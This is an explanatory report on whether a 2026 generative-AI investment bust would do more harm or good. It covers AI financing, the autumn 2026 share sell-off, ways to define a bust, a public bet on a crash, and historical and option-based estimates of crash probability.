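# Would a generative AI bust do more harm or good? How to judge a market crash that cuts both ways

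## The AI investment boom and the fall in share prices in late 2026

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Training and running such software takes a lot of computing power, or compute, and technology companies have since spent heavily on the chips and data centres that provide it. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, and the AI build-out is the biggest capital expenditure boom in decades.

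AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and investors began to ask whether an AI bust was coming. A bust is a large and lasting fall in investment in AI, usually with a crash in share prices. It would cost people savings and jobs, but it might also slow a technology that many researchers, and some of the executives who sell it, think companies are developing too fast. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a September essay that even a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used it to make their models safer. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes the essay in its coverage of the first day of trading in Anthropic's shares. As of early December, nobody knows whether the fall in prices is a pause or the start of a bust.

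### Who pays for the boom

A few very large cloud companies, the hyperscalers, build most of the data centres. They include Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. They had very profitable businesses before generative AI, and for most of the boom those profits covered much of the cost. In its Financial Stability Report of 13 November, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), noted that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until this year. This is from a Chinese summary of the report by 樊 (2026), *美联储重磅报告*.

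By October 2026 companies had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, about five times the total for 2023, according to *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026), a Reuters account of the same report. Such debt now makes up nearly a third of what non-financial companies with good credit ratings raise by issuing bonds, up from under 6 per cent three years ago.

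Even that understates what the big companies have promised to pay. If no lender will trust a small developer with the money to build a data centre, a hyperscaler can sign a long lease on the finished building or guarantee the developer's loan, and the lender then relies on the hyperscaler. Very little of this appears as debt in the hyperscaler's accounts until the lease begins or the guarantee falls due. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reported that by the second quarter of 2026 seven large technology companies had over $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments and nearly $1 trillion of leases that had yet to start, against less than $1 trillion of ordinary debt. The Fed concluded that in a downturn the largest firms could absorb losses that would sink smaller ones, but that they also stand to lose much more than their balance sheets suggest.

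The neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out AI chips, are less able to absorb losses. They have no older business to draw on, and they have borrowed heavily to buy the chips.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, depend on investors, except for Google, whose parent has profits to spend. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. It was still unprofitable under standard accounting rules when it sold shares to the public in November. It chose shares over loans because it already had $6.2 billion of debt and lenders had begun charging more, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, an Associated Press story.

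Nvidia designs the processors at the centre of the boom and has used its enormous profits to finance its customers. It owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Nebius. It has also promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of any CoreWeave computing capacity that other customers don't buy. Critics call the pattern circular financing, because some of the money that Nvidia invests in a customer comes back to it as revenue. In late October it also put $3 billion into a share sale by Meta, a large, established company.

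There is a respectable case for doing this. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that AI developers are the first start-ups to need tens of billions of dollars to get started. Michael Cusumano of the MIT Sloan School of Management makes a more defensive point in The Standard's *Nvidia's web of AI bets*, an AFP report: if Nvidia used its profits to run data centres itself, it would compete with its biggest customers and attract antitrust complaints. But the practice makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much demand is real. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told AFP that a chip sale to Microsoft is better evidence of demand when Microsoft is serving OpenAI and OpenAI has paying customers. If CoreWeave buys the same chip with Nvidia's money, the sale is weaker evidence.

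Estimates of the size of these arrangements differ. Financial Express' *Jensen Huang Resignation LIVE* puts Nvidia's obligations to other firms at around $400 billion. Foroohar, in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, puts its vendor financing (a supplier's funding of its own customers) at just under $700 billion. She compares this with the $1.3 billion that Cisco, which sold network equipment to the internet companies of the 1990s, had at risk in March 2001. The comparison is probably unfair, because her Cisco figure covers only financed leases, while Nvidia's support for its customers also includes shareholdings and promises to buy. The mechanism she describes matters more than the ratio. When Cisco's customers could not repay, Cisco cut its lending, so they ordered less equipment and Cisco's sales fell.

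### Why revenue has to keep growing

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to analyze because the company had to publish its accounts before its shares could trade. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion in 2025, and was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Business Today gives $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, so third-quarter revenue must have been about $16.9 billion, more than in the previous two quarters together.

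But Anthropic has also signed leases and contracts that oblige it to spend some $900 billion on compute and infrastructure. More than $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, and over $450 billion by 2030. Anthropic is growing very fast, but if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, it would bring in about $68 billion over the next year, not quite enough to cover that year's commitments, even before salaries.

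The same reasoning applies to the whole supply chain. OpenAI signed a $300 billion data-centre deal with the software company Oracle in 2025. Oracle has to spend money on the buildings well before OpenAI has paid for them, and OpenAI can pay only if its customers or investors provide enough money in time. Because builders and lenders committed themselves based on forecast growth, flat revenue can bring down a company's share price, even if that revenue is high.

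### From the record to the lows

A bubble is a rise in prices well beyond what companies' future earnings could justify, which lasts as long as buyers expect to sell to somebody else for more. Whether a rise is a bubble is a matter of judgement, and people usually agree on it only afterwards. A correction is a fall of at least 10 per cent in a share index from its recent high, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20 per cent. Since 1983 only five of 15 corrections from all-time highs have turned into bear markets, according to Chris Larkin at E*Trade, quoted in a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit. A sell-off is a fall in prices of any size.

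The stock indexes cited here are American. The Nasdaq Composite covers the shares on the Nasdaq exchange and is weighted heavily toward technology companies. The Nasdaq 100 covers the exchange's largest companies, and the S&P 500 covers 500 large companies across industries.

On 6 October the Composite and the S&P 500 closed at records of 27,599.79 and 7,818.93 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum*, 2026). Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion. UBS's head of equities remained keen on AI but pointed out that the gains were coming from fewer and fewer shares.

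Shares in neoclouds fell first. CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN each lost at least 30 per cent during October as investors worried that credit for AI projects was becoming scarce. In the midterm elections of 3 November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress and many governorships, and investors expected this to bring closer scrutiny of AI and slower approval of data centres. On 5 November the Composite fell 5.5 per cent, its worst day since April 2025, and the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters story, put the Composite nearly 12 per cent below its record, a large enough fall to count as a correction. Losses that day varied widely between companies. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) fell 17 per cent and Nvidia 9 per cent, while Amazon and Alphabet each fell 2.2 per cent.

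A week later, on 12 November, Huang resigned from Nvidia with immediate effect, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over in the interim.

Anthropic went ahead with its flotation regardless. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The offering raised $81.3 billion. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, but hopes that the worst was over lasted only about 24 hours.

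On Friday 20 November Reuters reported that US regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia's shares fell 14 per cent. The S&P 500 fell for the seventh day in a row, losing 3.7 per cent, and it too entered a correction. The Nasdaq 100 lost 5.6 per cent and ended its worst week since the pandemic reached America in March 2020.

Nvidia reinstated Huang the following Monday and its shares rose sharply. The rally lasted until Wednesday 25 November, when the sell-off reached its lows. The Nasdaq 100 dropped more than 4 per cent and briefly re-entered a bear market during the day, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Anthropic, which had fallen below its $83 offer price the day before, lost another 9 per cent and traded just under $75. People who had bought at the opening price four trading days earlier were down by a third.

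Prices then recovered, and all three main American indexes finished that week above the previous Friday's close. They gained again over the week to 4 December, despite a bad last day. At the close on 3 December the Composite was about 10 per cent below its record. On 4 December it fell 2.37 per cent to 24,186.78, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported. That left it 12.4 per cent below the record, close to its level after the post-election fall a month earlier. The S&P 500 was only 6.7 per cent below its close of 6 October.

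Two pieces of news had arrived together. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion. This was roughly the same as at the end of September and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal target for the fourth quarter, implying a target of a little over $60 billion. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, had received a muted response. The news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly filing, one day after senators had questioned Huang about the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

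The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, again a Reuters story, led with Nvidia. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* attributed the fall to OpenAI. The losses give some support to Kiplinger's account, because CoreWeave fell 12.2 per cent and Oracle 9.5 per cent, more than Nvidia's 7.8 per cent, while OpenAI's rival Anthropic gained 4.1 per cent. The OpenAI figure is somewhat uncertain because it came from people familiar with the matter and not from published accounts.

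### The reported causes

Analysts offered three broad explanations for the sell-off, on top of Nvidia's own troubles, and they overlap a good deal.

Interest rates are the most general explanation. If a company will earn most of its profits years from now, its shares lose value when rates rise, because investors can get a better return from safe government bonds. When bonds yield 4 per cent, $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 today. RTTNews' *Tech-Heavy Nasdaq Jumps To New Record Closing High* (2026) gave the ten-year US government yield as 5.31 per cent on 5 October. At that yield, the same $100 is worth about $60.

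But higher rates alone don't explain the timing well. The Nasdaq set its record while bond yields were close to their highest in decades, and yields then fell to 4.82 per cent on 25 November as frightened investors moved into bonds. The argument is stronger when it is about borrowing. Derek Halpenny, head of global markets research at the bank MUFG, called Huang's return "a sideshow" in the Financial Times report and said that higher rates were undermining confidence in the financing behind the AI expansion. A company can manage with expensive credit for a while, but it gets into difficulty if it needs a new loan after lenders have become nervous.

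iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reported that after the sell-off began, some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI debt and some companies shelved planned bond offerings. The rating agency Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to replace loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029. On 5 November, the price of a five-year credit default swap on CoreWeave's debt, a contract that pays out if the company defaults, reached a record 1,267.9 basis points. At that price, a lender had to pay nearly $13 a year to insure $100 of the debt. Lower government yields do little to help a company in that situation.

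There had been warnings. In September and October, before the elections and before Huang resigned, 87 per cent of the market contacts in the Fed's survey named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50 per cent in the spring, though the survey had only 23 respondents.

Expected limits on data centres best explain how share prices moved in the first week of November. UBS analysts estimated that possible construction pauses put around 30 per cent of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk. Pauses would mean lost or late sales for chipmakers and neoclouds, but they could benefit hyperscalers. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners still liked the hyperscalers in late November because they already own many data centres, which gain value if rivals cannot build new ones. That would also explain why Alphabet and Amazon lost so little on a day when AMD lost a sixth of its value.

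The remaining explanation is doubt about whether customers will ever pay enough to justify the spending. This doubt had existed throughout the boom, and the OpenAI report added a figure to support it. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted by Kiplinger, called the report arguably the worst news since the sell-off started, because the case for AI shares depends on demand growing exponentially.

### Falling prices and growing revenue

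Earnings did not collapse in the autumn of 2026. At the start of October, analysts expected S&P 500 companies' profits to be more than 30 per cent higher than a year before, thanks largely to AI-related companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record high close as investors focus on earnings*. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that demand for computing still exceeded supply. Foroohar thought even Nvidia's November results were stronger than one might have expected, given the turmoil at the company.

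Nvidia's revenue offers limited reassurance because it comes from its customers' capital expenditure. It stays high for as long as they keep building, whether or not anybody pays to use what they build. Revenue from the people and businesses who use AI is a better test. That revenue was growing very fast at Anthropic but had apparently stopped growing at OpenAI, the other leading independent developer.

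Lango thinks customers are probably moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, which would mainly hurt OpenAI and the companies that built data centres for it. If customers have instead stopped increasing their spending on AI altogether, the problem is much wider. Anthropic's published accounts end on 30 September, and OpenAI's reported stall came in the following two months, so the accounts don't show whether customers switched during the stall.

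## Deciding which kind of bust is meant

On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's shares were about 34 per cent below their record close, but the companies that buy its chips were still building data centres. That day Amazon said it wanted to borrow another $13 billion, and shares in the data-centre company Hut 8 jumped after it agreed a $7.2 billion lease with a developer of frontier models, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). A day later Alphabet's shares fell 2.8 per cent because it planned to spend $17 billion on a new data-centre campus in Georgia, as dpa-AFX reported in *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026).

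The word "bust" can refer to at least five different events, and which one matters depends on who is asking. A pension saver cares about share prices. Somebody who hopes for slower AI progress cares about how much computing power frontier developers can still afford, which share prices affect only indirectly.

### Five kinds of bust

If share prices fall while building continues, this is strictly speaking a sell-off and not a bust, however steep the fall. It can happen just because investors put a lower value on future profits, perhaps after interest rates rise or when they realize they had paid too much. Shareholders bear the loss, and companies that had planned to sell new shares get into trouble first. The sign of a sell-off is that prices fall while spending plans stay the same and companies keep signing leases, which is how things looked in early December.

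If lenders withdraw, the heavily indebted neoclouds will probably default first. A failed refinancing or a drop in AI chip rents could trigger the defaults. Outsiders would see cancelled bond sales, then missed payments and bankruptcies. Rents may give the earliest warning. Goldman Sachs treats them as a leading indicator, according to Dune's *AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, and they showed no sign of distress in August, when an hour on one of Nvidia's B200 chips cost $6.17.

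The economist Dean Baker (2026) points out in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* that bankruptcy wipes out a company's shareholders while the useful parts of the company keep operating. So a credit bust could stop new construction but leave existing data centres running much as before, perhaps under new owners who had bought them cheaply.

A cut in capital expenditure by the hyperscalers would be a bigger event, because they pay for most data-centre construction. They might cut because their data centres were half empty, or because shareholders kept punishing them for spending, as Alphabet's did on 2 December. The hyperscalers would survive. Chipmakers, construction firms and the neoclouds that rent computing power to the hyperscalers would suffer first. The cut would show up in the hyperscalers' quarterly results, and probably earlier in their spending forecasts, because leases and contracts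 already signed would keep some money flowing for a while.

A frontier developer could also fail, or a richer company could absorb it. Developers that lose money depend on repeated funding rounds, so one failed round might be enough to cause this. The cause could also have little to do with AI, such as fraud or a boardroom fight. Companies that had built data centres for that developer, such as Oracle in OpenAI's case, would suffer next. Warning signs would include late payments to suppliers, a share sale at a lower valuation and talk of a merger. But if the buyer kept the researchers, or customers moved to a rival, the amount of AI research might hardly change.

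The deepest bust would come if AI itself disappointed. New models would stop improving in ways that customers pay for, revenue would fall at all the developers at once, and research funding would disappear. People in the field call such a period an AI winter. Start-ups that sell AI products would probably fail first because they have the smallest reserves. Developers would probably then lay off researchers and train smaller models. A price war could look similar from outside, at least for a few months. If cheap or free models become good enough for most people, the leading developers' revenue may fall even though the technology works better than ever.

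One kind of bust can set off another. Low share prices make it harder to raise money, a developer that can't raise money can't pay for its data centres, and the owners of those data centres then can't repay their lenders. But the chain can stop at any point, and China is an example of how far share prices can fall before anything else does.

### China's crash of October 2026

On 26 October Reuters reported that the STAR50, an index of leading AI and semiconductor companies on the Chinese mainland, had fallen 40 per cent in less than four months, losing some $480 billion in market value. The American Nasdaq was then only 6 per cent below its record. Republic World's *In China, the AI Bubble Has Already Burst* reprints the Reuters story.

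Reuters found no obvious trigger. Traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. That threat helps to explain why shares in Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts, had fallen roughly 60 per cent since the summer. High prices may explain much of the rest of the crash, because very expensive shares can fall a long way without any bad news about the technology. At its peak the STAR50 traded at nearly 250 times its companies' earnings over the previous year. After the crash it still traded at around 100 times earnings, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq 100.

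Baker wrote a week later that the crash had happened while Chinese AI was taking a growing share of the world market. His evidence is a link to the rankings on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests on to models from many companies. Those rankings cover only OpenRouter's own traffic, which leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and large companies that buy directly from an AI company, so they are weak evidence about the world market. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that software developers did not abandon Chinese models when Chinese shares fell.

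The companies that Reuters names make chips, robots and optical parts, not the language models that were gaining users. Share prices in China did fall while use of the technology grew, but partly because the index and the rankings cover different businesses. It would be more striking if the same companies had lost 40 per cent of their value while their own products spread.

The crash may also affect the technology later. Reuters expected it to slow fundraising by technology companies, and Hong Hao, chief investment officer at Lotus Asset Management in Hong Kong, said it would stop many companies from listing their shares. A company that can't list has less to spend on next year's research.

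China had already been through a different kind of bust, in data centres rather than shares. Local governments and investors proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 alone, and at least 150 were running by late 2024. Many stood underused because some builders had ignored demand and others had mainly wanted the cheap land and electricity that came with a data centre. The monthly rent for a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips fell from 180,000 yuan to 75,000 (about $24,000 to $10,000), according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, which summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review. The bust hit the data centres' owners but not Chinese AI research. In the same period, the Chinese developer DeepSeek rose to prominence with a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers.

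### Writing a definition that can be checked

Two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a bust has happened, unless they settle in advance what to measure, how far it must fall, how long it must stay down, by what date this must happen, and whose figures count. If they leave out the duration, a drop lasting one afternoon could count as a bust, and if they leave out the date, a forecast of a bust can never turn out wrong.

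The choice of measure matters most because it determines which kind of bust the definition picks out. Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by*, a question on a site where people bet on future events, is strict in most respects. It requires three conditions from a list to be met within 90 days, and press reports of a downturn don't count. The list includes a 50 per cent fall in Nvidia's shares from their peak, the same for the server maker Super Micro Computer, a fall in a fund of semiconductor shares, the bankruptcy of OpenAI, and a rent below $1 for an H100 chip. Three of those conditions concern only share prices, so the question could resolve to "yes" even if work continued on every building site. A reader who saw only the "yes" would not know whether OpenAI had gone bankrupt.

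Another betting question, *AI bubble pops in 2026?*, has a definition that depends partly on the press. One way for it to resolve to "yes" is a fall of at least 15 per cent in the Nasdaq 100 within three months, but only if major financial media explicitly attribute the fall to an "AI bubble burst" or something similar. The index fell 16.6 per cent between its record close on 6 October and the close on 25 November, so the remaining issue is how the media explained the fall. A Reuters story by Valetkevitch and Mathur, *Nasdaq, S&P 500 end down, but well off lows*, described the fall on 25 November as part of "an AI-related selloff". Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is similar enough to an "AI bubble burst", particularly since the story also mentions tariffs, inflation and the trouble at Nvidia.

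A collapse in investment might be defined as the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, as reported quarterly, being at least 30 per cent below its earlier quarterly peak for two quarters in a row before the end of 2028. The 30 per cent is arbitrary, and a different figure would do as long as everybody accepts it beforehand. The main drawback is delay. If the four companies cut their spending in January 2027, nobody could confirm a collapse under this definition until they reported their second-quarter results that summer.

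### A $25,000 bet on a crash

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety movement, found out how hard it is to decide which kind of bust is meant when he offered a bet on one. On 8 April 2025, in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, he offered to pay $3,125 if AI did not crash within a year, in return for $25,000 if it did. Those stakes are 1:8, not the 1:7 in the title, and break even if the chance of a crash is 11.1 per cent. At 1:7 he would have had to risk about $3,570, and the break-even chance would have been 12.5 per cent.

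The bigger problem was that he had named the stakes before defining a crash. He asked readers whether it should mean a 40 per cent slump in venture capital for AI start-ups, a 30 per cent slump in subscriptions, data-centre companies failing to pay their debts, or whatever a majority of readers said it was. A credit bust could easily bring one of these without the others.

Readers also disagreed about causes. One objected that a general market crash was likely enough to make the odds a bargain for Ellen, whatever happened to AI. Another suggested calling the bet off if AI and the wider market crashed together. Ellen did not want to exclude a general crash, because he planned to give his winnings to people who would campaign to restrict weakened AI companies. The cause of the companies' weakness didn't matter for that purpose.

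Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, took him up on it. A month after the offer the two men published their terms, with $5,000 from Ellen against $25,000 from Abramovitch, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (2025). At those stakes Ellen needed a chance of at least one in six to break even. There would be a crash if at least two of three things happened:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
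- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue was below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Anyone can check these criteria, but they don't describe the crash that Ellen expected. A reader, Emre Kaplan, noticed this within minutes. Ellen thought the most likely crash was one in which investors stopped funding AI companies while customers mostly kept paying, but the criteria required revenue to fall by half or more.

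Ellen replied that they were a compromise. He had first suggested measures of investment, but Abramovitch wanted to avoid anything that interest rates, tariffs or the broad market could move. They considered Anthropic's valuation, but Ellen worried that its executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price until they had no choice, much as homeowners hold on to their houses in a downturn. They also considered the size of a developer's next funding round, but a healthy company might raise a small extra sum. Another option was the share of AI companies among the start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor in new companies, but Abramovitch expected that share to react early to a downturn and Ellen expected it to react last.

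Eleven days after publication, Ellen cut his estimated chance of winning from one in four to one in eight, so he now expected to lose money. He said he would honour the bet anyway.

By early 2026, Ellen could no longer win the bet, as Lee Bousfield showed in the discussion of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025 and, on cautious assumptions, another $3.3 billion in the first two months of 2026. Anthropic had also passed its threshold for both years. That left Ellen with only the Nvidia criterion, which was not enough to win. Abramovitch replied that he had reached the same conclusion about a month earlier and had asked Ellen for payment.

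So Ellen lost the bet at least half a year before AI shares began to fall, and no crash in December 2026 could change that. The bet's weak point was its fixed dollar thresholds. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than 80 times the amount in the bet, so it could have fallen by 90 per cent without helping him. In an industry that grows this fast, a threshold should be set as a percentage below the latest peak. The result is good evidence against an early collapse in revenue, but we can learn very little from it about the investment crash Ellen had in mind.

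### Whether the Nasdaq entered a bear market

Anyone using the 20 per cent rule for a bear market still has to decide which index to use and whether it has to close below the threshold, even though share indexes look much easier to judge because their figures come out every day.

News reports use "the Nasdaq" for both the Nasdaq Composite and the Nasdaq 100. For the Composite, a bear market meant a close at or below about 22,080, 20 per cent under its record. Its lowest close was 22,618, on 20 November, according to CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026). That was 18 per cent below the record, as CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq's gains for the year* also reported, so on closing prices the Composite had a correction, not a bear market.

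The Nasdaq 100 came much closer. Its record close was 31,224.47, according to finanzen.at's *The Nasdaq-100 Is Down More Than 10% From Its High* (2026), which put its bear-market line at 24,979.58. The index fell below that line during trading on 25 November. The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) gives the day's low as 24,910 in one paragraph and 24,970 in another, and even the higher figure is below the line, by less than ten points. The index then recovered to close near 26,047, so whether a bear market had begun depends on whether prices during the day count or only that day's close.

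The close on 20 November is the hardest case. On 25 November the Nasdaq 100 closed about two percentage points further below its record than the Composite did. If the gap was similar on 20 November, when the Composite was down 18 per cent, the Nasdaq 100 closed almost exactly 20 per cent below its record, the threshold for a bear market. Press reports differed accordingly. The Financial Times wrote that the index "re-entered" a bear market on 25 November, which implies that it had been in one before. Valetkevitch and Mathur wrote only that it was "flirting with" one.

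In a case this close, the choice of peak could decide whether the fall counts as a bear market. The Business Times measured the fall from the highest price during trading, 31,361, and so did EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). That peak puts the 20 per cent line at about 25,089, some 110 points higher, so a close just under 25,000 on 20 November would pass the bear-market threshold by about 90 points.

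## Estimating how likely a bust is

Records of share prices go back more than two centuries, but companies have been spending heavily on generative AI for only a few years. Most estimates of the chance of an AI bust are therefore estimates of the chance that AI shares will crash, and it takes further judgement to estimate the chance that investment will fall. The evidence comes from earlier booms, option prices, bubble warnings from experts and journalists, surveys, and bets.

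### How often booms have ended in crashes

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anybody can identify a bubble in advance. He argues that shares that have risen a lot don't, on average, go on to do unusually badly. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, checked this against every case from 1928 to 2012 in which an American industry's shares returned at least 100 per cent in two years and beat the market by that much. They excluded industries that were recovering from a slump, which left 40 run-ups. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40 per cent within the next two years.

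Of the 40 run-ups, 21 ended in a crash. The chance of such a fall in a random two-year period since 1928 was only 14 per cent, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles?* (2017). The chance of a crash rose with the steepness of the run-up, from 20 per cent for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 53 per cent at 100 points and 80 per cent at 150.

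Fama was still right about average returns, which roughly matched the market's over the following two years. Some industries kept rising. American health-care shares doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained more than 65 per cent a year for three years. Even in the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices took another six months to peak, on average, and rose 30 per cent in that time. An investor who sold as soon as an industry looked like a bubble would have avoided the crashes but missed a lot of gains.

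*Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) studied whole national stock markets instead of industries and gives a much more reassuring figure. Its data covered 42 markets from 1900 to 2014, according to *Market Bubbles* (2016), NBER's summary of the paper. A market doubled within a single year 72 times, and it halved the following year in only three of those cases (O'Mahony, *Bubble phobia will cost investors*). About 10 per cent of the doublings ended with the market losing its whole gain. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) made similar counts for 232 years of American prices.

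| Study | Boom | Crash | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and colleagues | US industry doubles in two years and beats the market by 100 points | Falls 40% within two years | 21 of 40 |
| Goetzmann | National market doubles in one year | Halves in the next year | 3 of 72 |
| Goetzmann and colleagues | US market gains 50% in three years | Loses the whole gain within five years | 50 of 394 (overlapping periods) |
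| Goetzmann and colleagues | US market doubles in three years | Loses the whole gain within five years | 10 of 65 (overlapping periods) |

Much of the gap comes from different definitions of a crash. Suppose shares rise from 100 to 200 and then drop to 120. *Bubbles for Fama* counts that as a crash because the shares have lost 40 per cent, but Goetzmann doesn't, because the market hasn't halved and people who bought at 100 are still ahead. Industries also swing more than whole markets, since bad news for one industry often doesn't affect others.

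Goetzmann and colleagues also studied industries, using almost the same definition of a boom as *Bubbles for Fama*, and got much the same result. They found 52 booms between 1871 and 1938 and 48 between 1926 and 2024, and in both periods prices were roughly flat on average afterwards. The teams agree that crashes are more common after a boom, but they disagree about why. Goetzmann and colleagues think that booming industries are simply volatile, so another big gain and a big loss both become more likely. Greenwood and colleagues found that the chance of another 40 per cent gain actually fell, and that crashes were more frequent than past volatility alone would explain. In a set of slides, Richardson (2018) reported that industries that had fallen steeply were also more likely to crash afterwards. That supports the volatility explanation, because a collapsing industry is not a bubble.

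This dispute matters a lot to anyone betting against AI shares, because volatile shares can also rise sharply. It matters less for estimating the chance of a bust, since an industry that is likely to crash because it is volatile is still likely to crash.

The small number of cases is a bigger problem. If the 40 run-ups were independent, 21 crashes would be consistent with a true crash rate between about 37 and 68 per cent. But four of the run-ups were part of the dot-com boom, and several others were part of the boom of the late 1920s, so the real range is wider.

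AI also spans more than one industry. A forecaster who looks only at chipmakers and neoclouds will probably find a steeper rise, and so a higher crash rate, than one who looks at the whole Nasdaq.

### What option prices implied about Nvidia

Option prices reflect what investors with money at stake expect now. In 2024 the writer Benjamin Todd noted that Nvidia's implied volatility was about 60 per cent, and said this gave the shares about a 15 per cent chance of falling by more than half in a year. One reader replied that the option's delta was the best guide to such a chance. Another looked up the delta and got about 5 per cent. Nearly the same inputs produce both estimates, although they look contradictory.

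The option in question is a put, which lets its owner sell a share at a set price, the strike. A put with a strike of $50 on a $100 share is worth exercising only if the share price halves. Implied volatility is the size of yearly price swings that would justify the put's market price. The standard Black-Scholes formula values a put at

K e^(−rT) N(−d2) − S N(−d1)

where S is the share price, K the strike, r the interest rate and T the time in years. N(x) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, falls below x. If σ is the volatility, then

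d2 = [ln(S/K) + (r − σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

d1 = d2 + σ√T

With a share price of $100, a strike of $50, one year to run, 5 per cent interest and 60 per cent volatility, d2 is 0.94 and d1 is 1.54, so N(−d2) is about 17 per cent and N(−d1) is about 6 per cent.

N(−d2) is the chance that the share ends the year below the strike, which is what Todd wanted to know. N(−d1) is the size of the put's delta, which measures how the put's price responds to the share's. If the share rises by $1, the put loses about 6 cents. The delta is smaller than the probability because it also reflects how low the share price is when the put pays out. When the share ends below $50, its average price is about $37. Multiplying $37 by the 17 per cent chance and taking off a year's interest gives about $6, or 6 per cent of today's share price.

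Traders often use delta as a shortcut for probability. This works fairly well for options that expire soon on shares with low volatility, because the gap between d1 and d2, which is σ√T, is then small. For a one-year option on Nvidia the gap was about 0.6, enough to change an estimate of 17 per cent to 6 per cent.

The same confusion also led a reader in that discussion to conclude that traders were pricing in a very strange disaster. The reader noticed that a put with a $450 strike cost $13. If it paid out only 5 per cent of the time, the average payout had to be $260, which meant that Nvidia would typically have fallen to $190. But if the share stood at $900, the formula gives a put with that price and delta about a 14 per cent chance of paying out, with an average payout of around $100, which doesn't require a strange disaster.

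Even the 17 per cent probably overstates the chance that investors see, because they dislike crashes and will pay extra for insurance against them. This pushes up the price of puts and so the implied chance. The formula builds this in by assuming that shares earn no more than the interest rate. If investors expected Nvidia to return 15 per cent a year, the same calculation would give about 13 per cent.

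Timing makes a larger difference, in the opposite direction, because N(−d2) reflects only the price on the last day. On the same assumptions, the chance that the share halves at some point during the year is about 31 per cent, including cases where it later recovers. This is the better figure to compare with *Bubbles for Fama*, which counted falls at any point in the period.

Raising the option figure further because of what happened after earlier booms would probably be a mistake. Todd suggested that busts are more likely for shares that have risen a lot, and a reader asked whether he thought option traders were unaware of this. Todd agreed that option prices most likely included it already, though he thought markets were least efficient in big booms and busts.

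### Warnings in the press

In *Crying Wolf* (2026), Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis, of London Business School and the University of Cambridge, try to measure how much attention bubble warnings deserve. They had language models read 795,964 articles from The Economist, as Kurir's *Svetu preti finansijski krah* reports. The articles ran from 1843 to 2013, according to Portfolio's *Közel a piaci összeomlás egy friss tanulmány szerint, évekig tarthat a hatása* (2026). The researchers built an index from signs of speculation in the text, such as reports of euphoria or warnings from regulators, and compared it with 22 historical bubbles in ten countries.

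On average, the articles implied a 20 per cent chance of a severe market fall within six months. Such falls happened only 5.7 per cent of the time, so the press overstated the risk by a factor of about three and a half.

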